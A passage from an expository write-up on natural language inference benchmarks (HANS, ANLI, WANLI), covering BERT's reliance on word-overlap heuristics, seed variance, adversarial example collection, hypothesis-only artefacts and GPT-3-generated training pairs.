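| Subsequence | The senators paid in the office danced. | The senators paid in the office. | 0% |
| Subsequence | Before the actors presented the doctors arrived. | The actors presented the doctors. | 10% |
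| Constituent | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. | The senators ran. | 49% |
| Constituent | Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned. | The doctors resigned. | 0% |
| Constituent | The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker. | The lawyer saw the banker. | 22% |
| Constituent | The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author. | The athletes saw the author. | 1% |
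| Constituent | Probably the artists saw the authors. | The artists saw the authors. | 8% |

BERT's best result on non-entailed pairs was 49%, for clauses under "if", "unless" and similar words. It scored 100% on the matching entailed pairs, with words such as "because", so it had learned something about the difference between these words. But it scored 0% when the hypothesis was the other clause of the same kind of sentence. It scored 39% on non-entailed conjunctions but only 77% on entailed ones, its lowest result on any entailed type. This suggests that the 39% came partly from a greater tendency to reject hypotheses when the premise contained "and".

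The 0% on swaps of subject and object is the most surprising result, since other researchers had found that BERT could make verbs agree with their subjects, a task that requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues concluded that BERT probably had the necessary grammatical information but hadn't learned from MultiNLI how to use it for inference. DA, by contrast, has no access to word order, so it couldn't have learned to handle swaps from any training set.

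### How people did on the same sentences

Models might score near zero on a test because it is too hard or its labels are wrong. To check this, McCoy and colleagues divided HANS into 114 narrower categories, took 20 pairs from each, and had five workers on Mechanical Turk judge each pair. Each worker judged 57 pairs and ten very easy controls, such as a sentence paired with itself. The researchers discarded the 105 workers who got a control wrong, leaving 95. Three linguists who didn't know the project also judged one pair from each category.

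The remaining workers were right 76% of the time, and the linguists were right 97% of the time. The linguists' result makes it unlikely that bad labels explain the models' failures, though it comes from only three people. The workers' result shows that HANS is hard for people too, since workers on the same platform had scored 92% on MultiNLI in an earlier study. Some of the sentences in HANS are known to mislead readers. In a psycholinguistic experiment, some people who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" said afterwards that Jerry had played the violin.

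The workers, however, were about equally accurate on entailed pairs (75%) and the others (77%). If they had relied on the heuristics as the models seemed to, they would have done far better on entailed pairs. The human results therefore rule out the explanation that the models made the same mistakes as ordinary readers. People may still fall for a heuristic on particular sentence types, since errors in opposite directions could cancel out in the averages.

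### One hundred copies of BERT

The 2019 figures for BERT came from a single fine-tuned model. To find out how typical such a model is, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the random seed, which determined the starting weights of the new classification layer and the order of the training examples.

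All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI's development set. Their HANS scores were also similar in most categories, but on the non-entailed overlap pairs they ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points. The table gives the results for the five types of pair in that category, alongside the original model's.

| Non-entailed overlap pairs | Original model | Lowest of 100 | Mean of 100 | Highest of 100 |
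|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | 25% | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | 18% | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunction | 39% | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | 0% | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The original model was thus below average on all five types. The best of the 100 models scored 66.2% on swaps, but a reader who saw only the original model's result would conclude that BERT can't use the difference between subject and object at all. The best model's MultiNLI score would not have revealed how differently the two models handled swaps.

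The main finding of 2019 still holds, because no model scored above 14% on the non-entailed subsequence pairs or above 24% on the constituent pairs, and even the best was barely above chance on overlap. The finer comparisons from that year are not reliable. For example, McCoy and colleagues had noted that BERT did slightly worse than SPINN on non-entailed subsequences (4% against 6%), but BERT's own scores on these pairs ranged from 1% to 14%.

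A single run is therefore not enough to show that one model or training method beats another. With a standard deviation of 12 points, the difference between two runs of the same method has a standard deviation of about 17 points (12 × √2), so a new method's 15-point gain on non-entailed overlap pairs may be due to chance. Even three runs may not be enough. Ravuru and Srivastava's three BERT models averaged 9.5% on these pairs, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points. Researchers should report the number of runs and the range as well as the mean.

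The seed can also affect which heuristic a model learns. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, studied the same 100 models by blending the weights of two at a time:

θ = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, with α between 0 and 1.

Two models lie in the same region of good solutions if the blends between them do as well on MultiNLI as they do, and in separate regions if the loss rises partway between them. Juneja and colleagues found two groups of models. Those in the larger group tended to follow heuristics that depend on sentence structure, and those in the smaller group treated a sentence as an unordered set of words. Models that did well on the constituent pairs tended to belong to the group that did badly on overlap, so an average score across the heuristics can hide differences in behaviour.

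Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, traced the difference to BERT's later layers. They joined the early layers of one model to the late layers of another and tested the combined model on MultiNLI. When one model did well on overlap and the other did badly, accuracy barely fell if the join was early, but fell considerably if it was more than three quarters of the way through.

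All 100 models started from one pretrained BERT, and McCoy, Min and Linzen guessed that repeating the pretraining would make the results vary more. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) supports this. Two models with the same pretraining agreed on 88.3% of the non-entailed HANS pairs, while two with different pretraining seeds agreed on 81.9%.

Part of the instability comes from the test itself. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, split the variance of a model's accuracy over repeated runs into two parts. If Cᵢ is 1 when a run gets pair *i* right and 0 when it doesn't, then for *N* pairs

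Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σᵢ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σᵢ<ⱼ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ).

The first part is the variation of each pair on its own, and the second is how far pairs tend to be right or wrong together. For BERT, the standard deviation of the overall HANS score was 1.51 points, but it would have been only 0.10 if the pairs had varied independently. On MultiNLI, the two figures were 0.24 and 0.18. Pairs from the same HANS template are so alike that a model tends to get them all right or all wrong.

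By this measure, the score on the 30,000 pairs varies from run to run about as much as a score on 130 independent pairs would, since 30,000 × (0.10/1.51)² is about 130. Generating more sentences from the same templates would do little to steady the score. Zhou and colleagues recommend building test sets with more varied grammar and vocabulary, and reporting both parts of the variance.

### Limits of the templates

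HANS covers only the three heuristics its builders had thought of, so a model can do well on it and still use other shortcuts, including others that involve word overlap. *Looking at the Overlooked* also reports a reverse bias, in which models take a lack of shared words as a sign of non-entailment. On pairs with less than 20% overlap, BERT got 96.7% of the non-entailed pairs right but only 55.5% of the entailed ones. HANS contains no pairs with such low overlap.

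The sentences in HANS are also artificial. Few people would write "The judge by the actor stopped the banker", and half the pairs contradict the heuristics, compared with about 11% of the MultiNLI pairs with complete overlap. A HANS score therefore doesn't estimate how often a model will make mistakes on ordinary text. The results of Joshi and colleagues also suggest that some of the failures may be due to rare constructions rather than to overlap.

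Finally, the templates are public, so anyone can generate training data from them. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new sentence pairs of the same types to MultiNLI, BERT's accuracy rose to 100% on all six parts of HANS. A high score therefore means little if the model has trained on such sentences, which is hard to rule out for a large language model. Madaan and colleagues searched the pretraining data of two models for runs of eight tokens (words or word pieces) that also occur in HANS, and found almost none. But such a search can miss new sentences from the same templates, because different nouns and verbs break up the matching runs.

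*Diversify Your Datasets* (2019) offers a partial remedy. It takes real MultiNLI premises that contain a chosen construction and uses templates to produce many variations of each. The researchers control how the training and test sentences differ, so they can test whether a model has learned an inference or only the form it took in training.

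## ANLI: test examples written by people to fool a model

HANS can only reveal shortcuts that its builders already suspected. For ANLI, Nie and colleagues had crowdworkers search for shortcuts over three rounds, using a procedure called HAMLET (Human-And-Model-in-the-Loop Enabled Training).

### How one round works

A writer on Mechanical Turk receives a premise of several sentences, which ANLI calls the context, and a target label. The instructions phrase the labels as "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" and "neither definitely correct nor definitely incorrect". The writer must write a hypothesis for which the target label is correct but the model predicts a different one.

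After each attempt, the writer sees the probability that the model gives to each label. If the model predicts the target label, the writer tries again with the same premise and label, up to five tries in the first round and ten in later rounds. The writer can tell from the probabilities whether a new wording has brought the model closer to a mistake.

After the model makes a mistake, the writer explains why the label is correct and why the example may have been hard for the model. The writer can't see how the model reached its answer, so the second part is a guess, and the explanations are better evidence about the label than about the cause of the error. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) found that words such as "confused", "probably" and "may" were common in these explanations.

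An apparent mistake by the model may be the writer's, so two other workers labeled each such pair, and a third did so if they disagreed. Writers earned a bonus for each model mistake that these workers confirmed, and the pay rose as the rounds became harder. The table shows where each kind of example ended up.

| Outcome | Destination |
|---|---|
| The model predicts the target label | Training set, without verification |
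| The model is wrong, and the first two verifiers both choose the writer's label | Training, development or test set |
| The model is wrong, and one of the first two verifiers and the third choose the writer's label | Training, development or test set |
| The model is wrong, but two verifiers agree on a different label | Training set only |
| The model is wrong, and the verifiers reach no agreement | Discarded |

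One example from the second round went through most of these steps. The premise is a Wikipedia passage that defines melee weapons as weapons for close combat and contrasts them with ranged weapons. The target label was contradiction. The writer submitted "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", and the model predicted entailment. The writer explained that such weapons are good for hand-to-hand combat but not for ranged combat. The first verifier chose contradiction, the second chose neutral, and the third broke the tie by choosing contradiction. The pair is now in the development set.

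The second verifier's judgment was reasonable, because the passage doesn't rule out throwing a melee weapon, such as a spear. The overlap heuristic would give the same answer as the model, since nearly all the main words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. But one example can't show that the model used this heuristic.

Nie and colleagues built the development and test sets entirely from verified model errors, and balanced the labels in the test set. They also used some writers' examples only for testing, to check whether models were learning individual writers' habits. By contrast, over four fifths of the training set consists of attempts that failed to fool the model, and nobody checked their labels.

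After each round, the researchers trained a new model on the new training set and the earlier data. After the first two rounds, that model became the adversary for the next round.

### The three rounds compared

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary model | BERT-Large | Set of RoBERTa-Large models | Set of RoBERTa-Large models |
| Adversary's training data | SNLI, MultiNLI | SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER, round 1 | SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER, rounds 1 and 2 |
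| Source of premises | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia and several other genres |
| Number of premises | 2,080 | 2,694 | 6,002 |
| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Development / test examples | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,200 / 1,200 |
| Apparent model errors | 29.68% | 16.59% | 17.47% |
| Verified model errors | 18.33% | 8.07% | 8.60% |
| Tries, mean / median | 3.4 / 2 | 6.4 / 4 | 6.4 / 4 |
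| Seconds per verified example, mean / median | 199 / 125 | 355 / 189 | 284 / 157 |

FEVER is a fact-checking dataset, and the researchers used a version that pairs each claim with evidence from Wikipedia. The adversary in rounds 2 and 3 was a set of RoBERTa models with different random seeds. The program picked one of them at random for each turn, which made it harder for writers to exploit one model's quirks.

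The verified error rate is the share of all collected examples that the model got wrong and whose labels the verifiers confirmed. The verifiers confirmed 62% of the apparent errors in round 1, but only about half in rounds 2 and 3. Without verification, about half the labels in a test set from those later rounds would have been doubtful.

On the development and test pairs, the writers and the first two verifiers agreed about as well as SNLI's annotators had. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was between 0.68 and 0.72 for ANLI's three rounds and 0.70 for SNLI. The comparison favors ANLI because its figures exclude the pairs that its verifiers rejected.

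The fall from 18.33% to 8.07% suggests that the round 2 adversary was much harder to fool. The higher limit on tries may account for a little of the fall, because failed attempts also count as examples, and writers with ten tries can make more of them on premises where nothing fools the model. Nie and colleagues point out that the rate is a fair measure of the model only if the writers' skill and the difficulty of the premises stay the same.

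In round 3, Nie and colleagues took premises from Wikipedia, news, fiction, court and presidential debate transcripts, WikiHow how-to guides, and longer passages from an RTE dataset. The verified error rate rose slightly, to 8.60%, but on the Wikipedia premises alone it fell again, to 6.92%. Based on the sizes of the two groups, the rate on the other genres was about 9.0%. The round 3 adversary was thus stronger than its predecessor on Wikipedia text, but the new genres raised the overall error rate. Much of the adversary's training data, including FEVER and both earlier rounds, came from Wikipedia.

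The mean number of tries writers needed follows the same pattern, rising from 6.4 in round 2 to 7.4 on round 3's Wikipedia premises. At round 2's mean of almost six minutes per verified example, a team planning a similar collection can expect 1,000 test examples to take about 99 hours of writing, plus time for verification.

### Test accuracy in 2019 and 2020

Nie and colleagues tested BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. XLNet is a pretrained model with a different architecture from the other two, and they never used it as an adversary. Chance accuracy is 33% in every round.

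| Model | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI, MultiNLI (round 1 adversary) | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| BERT | The same, plus round 1 | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% |
| BERT | The same, plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% |
| BERT | The same, plus rounds 1 to 3 | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% |
| BERT | SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER, rounds 1 to 3 | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% |
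| XLNet | SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER, rounds 1 to 3 | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MultiNLI | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER | 54.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| RoBERTa | The same, plus round 1 (round 2 adversary) | 68.7% | 19.3% | 22.0% |
| RoBERTa | The same, plus rounds 1 and 2 (round 3 adversary) | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4% |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER, rounds 1 to 3 | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |

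The score in the first row is zero because the round 1 test set contains only examples that this BERT model got wrong. RoBERTa, a stronger model trained on the same two datasets, got 47.6% of them right.

The adversaries in rounds 2 and 3 score above zero because each test example had to fool only the model that the program picked for that turn. Their scores of 19.3% and 20.4% are still far below chance, so an example that fooled one RoBERTa model usually fooled the others too. Nie and colleagues conclude that the writers found weaknesses of RoBERTa models in general rather than of one training run.

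These weaknesses distort comparisons with other models. With training data up to round 1, BERT scored 32.6% on round 2 and RoBERTa 19.3%. With data up to round 2, BERT scored 33.4% on round 3 and RoBERTa 20.4%. On MultiNLI, the RoBERTa models were more than four points ahead of the BERT models. (RoBERTa had also trained on FEVER in these comparisons, but the table shows that FEVER hardly changed its scores on rounds 2 and 3.)

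Training on all three rounds removes most, but perhaps not all, of RoBERTa's handicap. RoBERTa then leads XLNet by 6.2 points on round 1, which targeted BERT, but trails it by 1.8 points on round 2 and 3.9 on round 3. Its lead over BERT shrinks from 16.4 points on round 1 to less than one point on the other two. Some of these gaps are within sampling error, since an accuracy near 50% on 1,000 examples has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Still, the pattern is consistent enough to make rounds 2 and 3 a poor basis for ranking RoBERTa against models that were never the target.

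Nie and colleagues also conclude that each round is harder than the last. XLNet is the best check on this because no round's examples were written to fool it. Its accuracy fell from 67.6% in round 1 to 50.7% in round 2 and 48.3% in round 3, so most of the increase in difficulty came between rounds 1 and 2.

Adding a round's training data considerably raised accuracy on that round's test set. BERT gained 12.6 points on round 2 and 12.7 points on round 3 this way. Accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI hardly changed. With equal amounts of training data, ANLI examples helped more than ordinary ones.

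Models trained on ANLI probably gained a small advantage from learning the habits of individual writers, as Geva and colleagues had found for MultiNLI. Nie and colleagues compared accuracy on the whole test set with accuracy on examples by writers who appear only in that set, and called the difference negligible. But the models trained on all three rounds scored 3 to 5 points lower on these writers' examples. RoBERTa, for example, fell from 53.7% to 49.7%. The models trained on no ANLI data did no worse on them, so the examples don't seem to be harder in themselves.

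Other models did only a little better over the next year. On a leaderboard that Nie and colleagues updated in January 2021, ALBERT, a variant of BERT, had the highest scores on rounds 2 and 3, at 58.6% and 53.4%. GPT-3, by far the largest model on the list, scored 36.8%, 34.0% and 40.2% on the three rounds. Madaan and colleagues chose the round 3 development set for their 2024 study of large language models because they considered it the hardest part of ANLI.

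### What the hypotheses give away

Writing examples to fool a model should make the old annotation artefacts less useful, because a hypothesis with an obvious cue to its label is unlikely to fool a model that has learned the cue. To test this, Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa with and without the premises.

| Training data | Input | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER, ANLI | Premise and hypothesis | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
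| SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER, ANLI | Hypothesis only | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% |
| ANLI | Premise and hypothesis | 71.3% | 43.3% | 43.0% |
| ANLI | Hypothesis only | 51.0% | 42.6% | 41.5% |
| SNLI, MultiNLI | Premise and hypothesis | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |
| SNLI, MultiNLI | Hypothesis only | 33.1% | 29.4% | 32.2% |

When models are trained on all the data, seeing the premise raises accuracy by 24.1 points in round 1, but by only 2.6 in round 2 and 1.6 in round 3. The last two gains are small enough to be due to chance.

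Nie and colleagues take this as a sign of how hard the test is. They think RoBERTa could make so little use of the premises in the later rounds that it did no better than a model that wasn't given them. To rule out poor training data as the cause, they trained RoBERTa on ANLI alone, about 163,000 examples, and it reached 86.3% on the matched half of MultiNLI. BERT had needed 943,000 examples from SNLI and MultiNLI to do as well.

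This shows that a model can learn a good deal about inference from the ANLI training data. It doesn't quite rule out that the data is at fault, because RoBERTa is a stronger pretrained model than BERT and scores 90.8% when trained on SNLI and MultiNLI.

The other reading is that the hypotheses still contain cues. Without cues, a hypothesis-only model should score 33%, but this one scored 9 to 16 points higher. The cues are weaker than in SNLI, where the same model beat chance by about 37 points. They also seem to be different cues, since a model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI hypotheses did no better than guessing on ANLI, while one trained on ANLI hypotheses beat chance. Nie and colleagues accept that some bias remains in how people phrase hypotheses, and suggest that contradictions may contain more negation.

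Both readings can be true, because a test can be too hard for a model to use the premise successfully while its hypotheses still give away some labels. To interpret a score, we need to know whether the full model is relying on those clues in the hypotheses.

Saxon, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *PECO*, compared which test pairs RoBERTa models got right with and without the premise. On round 3, the full model scored 49.8% and the hypothesis-only model scored 48.1%. The researchers estimated that both were right on only about 27% of the pairs, and that the hypothesis-only model alone was right on another 21%. Two models with these accuracies would both be right on 24% of the pairs if their correct answers were independent, and on many more if the full model were just using cues from the hypothesis. The cues are therefore real, but most of the full model's score seems to come from something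 else.

Saxon and colleagues stress that hypotheses or premises alone revealed the labels in all ten datasets they tested, including those designed to prevent this leak.

*NLI Data Sanity Check* (Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues, 2021) provides a second kind of evidence. It took a RoBERTa model trained on the usual data and tested it on versions of ANLI with damaged sentences.

| Test sentences | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
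|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| Conjunctions removed | 70.2% | 49.0% | 46.5% |
| Verbs removed | 54.6% | 44.7% | 39.3% |
| Nouns removed | 43.7% | 36.0% | 32.4% |
| Words shuffled | 35.5% | 33.8% | 36.0% |

Shuffling keeps every word in the sentence, so a model that relied on single words in the hypothesis should still have done well. But accuracy fell almost to chance. This suggests that RoBERTa was using more than individual words, although a model may also fail on shuffled text because it has never trained on any. Removing conjunctions did not lower accuracy in rounds 2 and 3. Talman and colleagues think that dropping minor words from such long premises may even help a model find the essential information.

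They conclude that ANLI is a better test than MultiNLI, on which a BERT model still scored 69.8% after they removed the nouns. The comparison is loose because the two models differ. In another experiment, they removed all the nouns from RoBERTa's training data and tested the model on intact sentences. It still scored 57.6% on round 1, so it had learned something useful from sentences that often made little sense.

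The baseline for round 3 is therefore higher than chance. Nie and colleagues got 42.8% without showing the model any premises, and Saxon and colleagues got 48.1%. A score of 45% is well above chance but within this range. Only a score clearly above the range is good evidence that a model draws inferences from the premise.

### What the examples demand

Unlike HANS, where templates fix in advance what each example tests, ANLI was written without a plan for its content. Nie and colleagues had an expert tag 500 development examples per round with the kinds of inference they require. In the 2022 version of their paper, Williams, Thrush and Kiela extended this to all 3,200 development examples, using 40 types under five main headings. The annotator, a linguist, applied a tag only if a person would need that kind of inference to reach the label. The table gives an example and the frequency of each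 main type. The percentages total more than 100 because most examples need several kinds of inference.

| Type | Example | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | A 63-year-old coach becomes an analyst. "John Fox is under 60 years old." (contradiction) | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% |
| Basic (word meaning, negation, comparison, "and" and "or") | Dan burned his steak. "The steak was cooked for too long or on too high a temperature." (entailment) | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% |
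| Reference | Tim, a tutor, can't get through to a male student. "Tim gave up on her eventually." (contradiction) | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% |
| Tricky (syntax, implied meaning, wordplay) | Greg gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing. "He gave some of the information he felt comfortable sharing." (contradiction) | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% |
| Reasoning (outside facts, plausibility) | A biker collides with a lamppost. "The Lamppost was stationary." (entailment) | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% |

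The most common requirement in ANLI is knowledge that the premise doesn't state, such as the fact that lampposts don't move. HANS requires almost no such knowledge, since its labels depend on sentence structure and the meanings of a few words.

The label for the example about Greg depends on the everyday standard of entailment. In logic, a person who gave all of the information also gave some of it, so the hypothesis follows. The writer and both verifiers took "some" to imply "not all", which makes the hypothesis a contradiction. The model predicted entailment, which a logician might accept.

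Numerical reasoning became much rarer in round 3, but Nie and colleagues give conflicting figures for it, 10% in their table and 17% in their text. The 20.3% that Williams and colleagues found is the better figure, because it covers all 1,200 development examples of that round. It doesn't settle whether 10% or 17% was the mistake, since Williams and colleagues also found higher figures than Nie and colleagues for rounds 1 and 2, probably because they tagged examples as numerical more freely. The share of hypotheses that contain numbers also fell, from 30% and 27% in the first two rounds to 15% in the third.

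The figures by genre from Williams and colleagues suggest that the decline came from a change in the sources of the premises. Wikipedia articles tend to open with dates, and numerical examples make up 39.7% of the pairs with Wikipedia premises, compared with 17.2% of those with news, 10.5% of those with how-to guides and 3.5% of those with fiction. The decline might also mean that the adversary had learned to handle numbers, which Williams and colleagues expected to happen as adversaries trained on earlier rounds.

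The 39.7% appears to cover the Wikipedia pairs from all three rounds. If so, about 873 of those 2,200 pairs are numerical. Rounds 1 and 2 account for 793 of them, which leaves about 80 of the 200 Wikipedia pairs in round 3, or 40%. Writers working from Wikipedia were therefore still fooling the model with numbers about as often as in the earlier rounds.

Some tags are more reliable than others. A second linguist tagged a sample of 300 examples, and the two agreed 72% of the time on whether a main type applied. In the 2020 version of the paper, which used a sample of 200, Williams and colleagues reported agreement of 86% for numerical inference but only 61% for reasoning, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. The fall in numerical examples is therefore well supported, but the small rise in reasoning may not be real.

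To see which types were hardest, Williams and colleagues fine-tuned five models on SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER and ANLI and averaged the probability that each gave to the correct label. All five did best on numerical examples, with averages between 0.59 and 0.64. Williams and colleagues write that the tricky type was the hardest for all models, but in their figures this is true only of ALBERT, the strongest of the five. RoBERTa, XLNet and BART, another pretrained model, did worst on reference. Average probabilities mostly differed by only a few hundredths between types, so no single skill explains why ANLI was hard for these models.

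Some examples depend on the year they were written. One premise from round 2 describes a 2004 horror film, a remake of a 1978 film with the same title. The hypothesis is "Toolbox Murders is both 41 years old and 15 years old", and the label is entailment because those ages were correct in 2019, when the example was written. A model that uses the current date should now reject the hypothesis, but the test will mark that answer wrong.

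## WANLI: examples generated by a language model and labelled by people

ANLI relied on people to think up hard examples, and its writers needed several minutes for each one that worked. For WANLI (Worker-and-AI NLI), Liu and colleagues used GPT-3 for most of the writing and used people mainly to judge the results.

### Data maps

To choose which MultiNLI pairs GPT-3 should imitate, Liu and colleagues used a data map, which sorts training examples by how a model's predictions on them change during training. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, introduced the method. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), they record the probability pₑ that the model gives to an example's correct label. Over E epochs, this yields two numbers for each example:

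confidence: μ = (1/E) Σₑ pₑ

variability: σ = √[(1/E) Σₑ (pₑ − μ)²]

Confidence is the average of the recorded probabilities, and variability is their standard deviation. Plotting one against the other gives a map with three regions:

- **Easy examples** have high confidence and low variability, because the model gets them right from early on. In SNLI, one pairs a girl examining a rock with "Two men writing a draft of a speech", a contradiction. Most of SNLI and MultiNLI is in this region.
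- **Hard examples** have low confidence and low variability, because the model keeps getting them wrong. One SNLI premise has pedestrians walking down a street, the hypothesis is "The pedestrians are outside", and the official label is contradiction. The label is the mistake here.
- **Ambiguous examples** have high variability. In one, a woman wears a blue apron, and the hypothesis is "The woman is wearing a red dress." The label is neutral, since she could be wearing both, but a model that treats clashing colours as a sign of contradiction would be pulled the other way.

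"Ambiguous" describes the model's behaviour, and people may find such an example clear. When Swayamdipta and colleagues compared the map with the labels of SNLI's five annotators, they found that people agreed more on high-confidence examples. After accounting for confidence, variability did little to predict how much the annotators agreed.

Hard examples would have made poor seeds because many have wrong labels. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier to spot mislabelled examples from each example's confidence score, and it flagged about 15,000 examples in SNLI. They relabelled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged examples themselves, and judged 76% of the flagged ones to be mislabelled or unclear, compared with 4% of the others.

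Ambiguous examples also seemed the most useful for training. Swayamdipta and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on different thirds of SNLI and MultiNLI, then tested each resulting model on more data of the same kind and on NLI Diagnostics, a hand-made set of 1,105 pairs.

| Training examples | SNLI: own test | SNLI: Diagnostics | MultiNLI: own test (matched) | MultiNLI: Diagnostics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
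| All | 92.0% | 61.8% | 90.2% | 65.0% |
| Random third | 91.3% | 60.4% | 89.8% | 64.6% |
| Hardest third | 91.8% | 62.0% | 89.5% | 65.3% |
| Most ambiguous third | 92.2% | 63.5% | 90.1% | 66.9% |

The gains on Diagnostics are small. An accuracy near 62% on 1,105 pairs has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the table reports the best of three runs. But the ambiguous third of the training set also beat the full set on outside tests for two other tasks, so the advantage is probably real.

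Training on ambiguous examples alone doesn't always work, however. On WinoGrande, a fill-in-the-blank test of common sense, a model trained on only the most ambiguous 17% of examples did no better than chance. Replacing a tenth of them with easy ones was enough for it to learn.

Ambiguous examples also contain fewer cues, which is another reason to start from them. Gardner and colleagues repeated their word-by-word significance test on SNLI's ambiguous examples, after balancing the labels, and found far fewer words correlated with a label than in a random sample of the same size. Liu and colleagues suggest that many ambiguous examples are exceptions to a shortcut. A model learns the shortcut first and needs more epochs to learn the exceptions, so its predictions on them change during training.

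### From a MultiNLI pair to a WANLI pair

In the first of the four stages, Liu and colleagues collected the examples for GPT-3's prompts. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on MultiNLI for five epochs and used the most ambiguous 25% of pairs with each label as seeds. They left out the telephone conversations because the transcripts were too disjointed. For each seed, they found the four pairs with the same label whose representations in the fine-tuned model were closest to the seed's.

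One published seed, labelled entailment, has the premise "5 percent probability that each part will be defect free" and the hypothesis "Each part has a 95 percent chance of having a defect." Its four neighbours cover different subjects, but each divides a whole into two parts. In one, a statement about six states implies something about the other 44. In another, the premise that a destination is less crowded in spring, autumn and winter implies that it is most crowded in summer.

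The search for neighbours compares the vectors *h* that the model computes for the special marker at the start of each pair. There is a mathematical reason to expect it to find related problems. During fine-tuning, the gradient of the loss for the row of *W* that belongs to the correct label is

(p − 1)h,

where p is the probability of that label. Two pairs with the same label and similar vectors therefore push that row in nearly the same direction, so the last layer learns much the same thing from both. Whether this amounts to the same kind of reasoning is a matter of judgement. Liu and colleagues say that it usually does, based on reading many of the groups.

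In the second stage, GPT-3 writes new pairs. The prompt lists the five examples, with the seed last, and asks for a pair of sentences with the same relationship. The word between premise and hypothesis depends on the label: "Implication" for entailment, "Possibility" for neutral and "Contradiction" for contradiction. Liu and colleagues used Curie, the second-largest GPT-3 model, and sampled five new pairs from each prompt. From the prompt about defective parts, it produced:

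- Premise: "1 percent of the seats were vacant."
- Hypothesis: "99 percent of the seats were occupied."

GPT-3's new pair follows the same pattern with a different subject. The correct label is entailment, but the pair could also mislead a model that relies on surface cues, since the numbers differ and "vacant" and "occupied" are opposites, both of which usually suggest a contradiction.

The third stage discards weak output and selects the pairs most likely to be ambiguous. In the fourth stage, people review those pairs. The table shows how many pairs were left at each stage.

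| Point in the process | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Seeds from MultiNLI | 98,176 |
| Properly formatted pairs from GPT-3 | 372,404 |
| Left after simple checks | 287,241 |
| Selected as most ambiguous | 143,619 |
| Reviewed by workers | 118,724 |
| In WANLI | 107,885 |

The simple checks removed 79,278 pairs in which the hypothesis repeated the premise, and 4,732 that copied an example from the prompt. Building a similar dataset is therefore likely to require generating several times as many pairs as needed. The generation itself was cheap, at $677.89 in November 2021.

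### Estimating ambiguity without a label

The original measure of variability can't be applied to a newly generated pair, because it requires the correct label and a model that trained on the pair. Liu and colleagues replaced it with an estimate. They saved the RoBERTa model after each epoch of its training on MultiNLI, ran every saved version on the new pair, and calculated the standard deviation of the probability for each of the three labels. The largest of the three is the estimated max variability:

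σ(x) = max over labels y of SDₑ[pₑ(y | x)].

Suppose that the five saved models give these probabilities for an invented pair:

| Label | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.21 |
| Neutral | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.19 |
| Contradiction | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

For entailment, the mean is 0.58 and the squared deviations from it add up to 0.228. Dividing by five and taking the square root gives the pair's score, 0.21. Liu and colleagues kept the highest-scoring half of the pairs, taking equal numbers from the prompts for each label.

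The maximum can be much higher than the true variability. If a reviewer labelled the invented pair a contradiction, its true variability would be only 0.04 and its confidence 0.08, so a data map would class it as hard. The estimate is still high because the model's predictions shifted between the two wrong labels.

To check the estimate, Liu and colleagues held out 1% of MultiNLI's training pairs, trained a model on the rest, and compared the estimates for the held-out pairs with the same pairs' variability in a model that had trained on them. The correlation was 0.527, which they call high, but it means the estimate accounts for only about 28% of the variation (0.527²). The filter therefore favours ambiguous pairs, but it will have kept many unambiguous pairs and discarded many ambiguous ones.

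### What the reviewers did

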